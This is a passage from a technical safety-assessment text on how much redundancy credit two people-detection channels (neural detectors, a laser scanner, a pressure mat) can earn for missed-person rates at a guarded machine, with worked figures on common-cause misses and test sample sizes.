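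Giving credit for hardware faults only is close to the approach that Gleirscher and colleagues describe in EN 50129. The usual formulas with a β of 2% apply to broken cameras and computers. For missed people, the assessor treats the pair as one detector. This is safe without any evidence about shared misses, because the people missed by both detectors can't outnumber those missed by the better one. At the measured fractions, the assessor would overstate the joint misses by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.8. The difficulty for the supplier is that one detector alone has to have a low enough miss rate for the application. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters if there are no misses, and a detector that only just meets the limit would need many more.

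The last option is to withhold redundancy credit for missed people unless the channels use different sensing principles. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, notes that channels can be less vulnerable to common causes if they measure different physical quantities. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* says that, for limits in what sensors can perceive, different sensor principles can often reduce the influence of common factors but not remove it entirely.

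A laser scanner beside the neural detector shows why the assessor should still ask for measurements. Suppose 1% of entries are arms reaching in above the scanner's beam, where the scanner always misses them. If the detector misses 5% of those arms, the pair misses

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

of all entries, or 500 in a million. That is worse than two neural detectors with a shared fraction of 0.36. If workers reach in above the beam on only 0.1% of entries, the figure falls to 50 in a million. The builder could achieve this with a higher guard or a second scanner.

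In this case, a small test can settle much of the question because the scanner's blind spot is known. If the detector finds 299 out of 299 staged arms, its miss rate for them is below 1%, and if people reach in on 1% of entries, this adds at most 100 joint misses per million entries. A simpler second channel may make the argument even easier. *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) analyses a pair with one software-based channel and one hardware-only channel. A pressure-sensitive mat wired to a relay would be closer to that arrangement than a second neural network, and an engineer could check where it responds by stepping on it.
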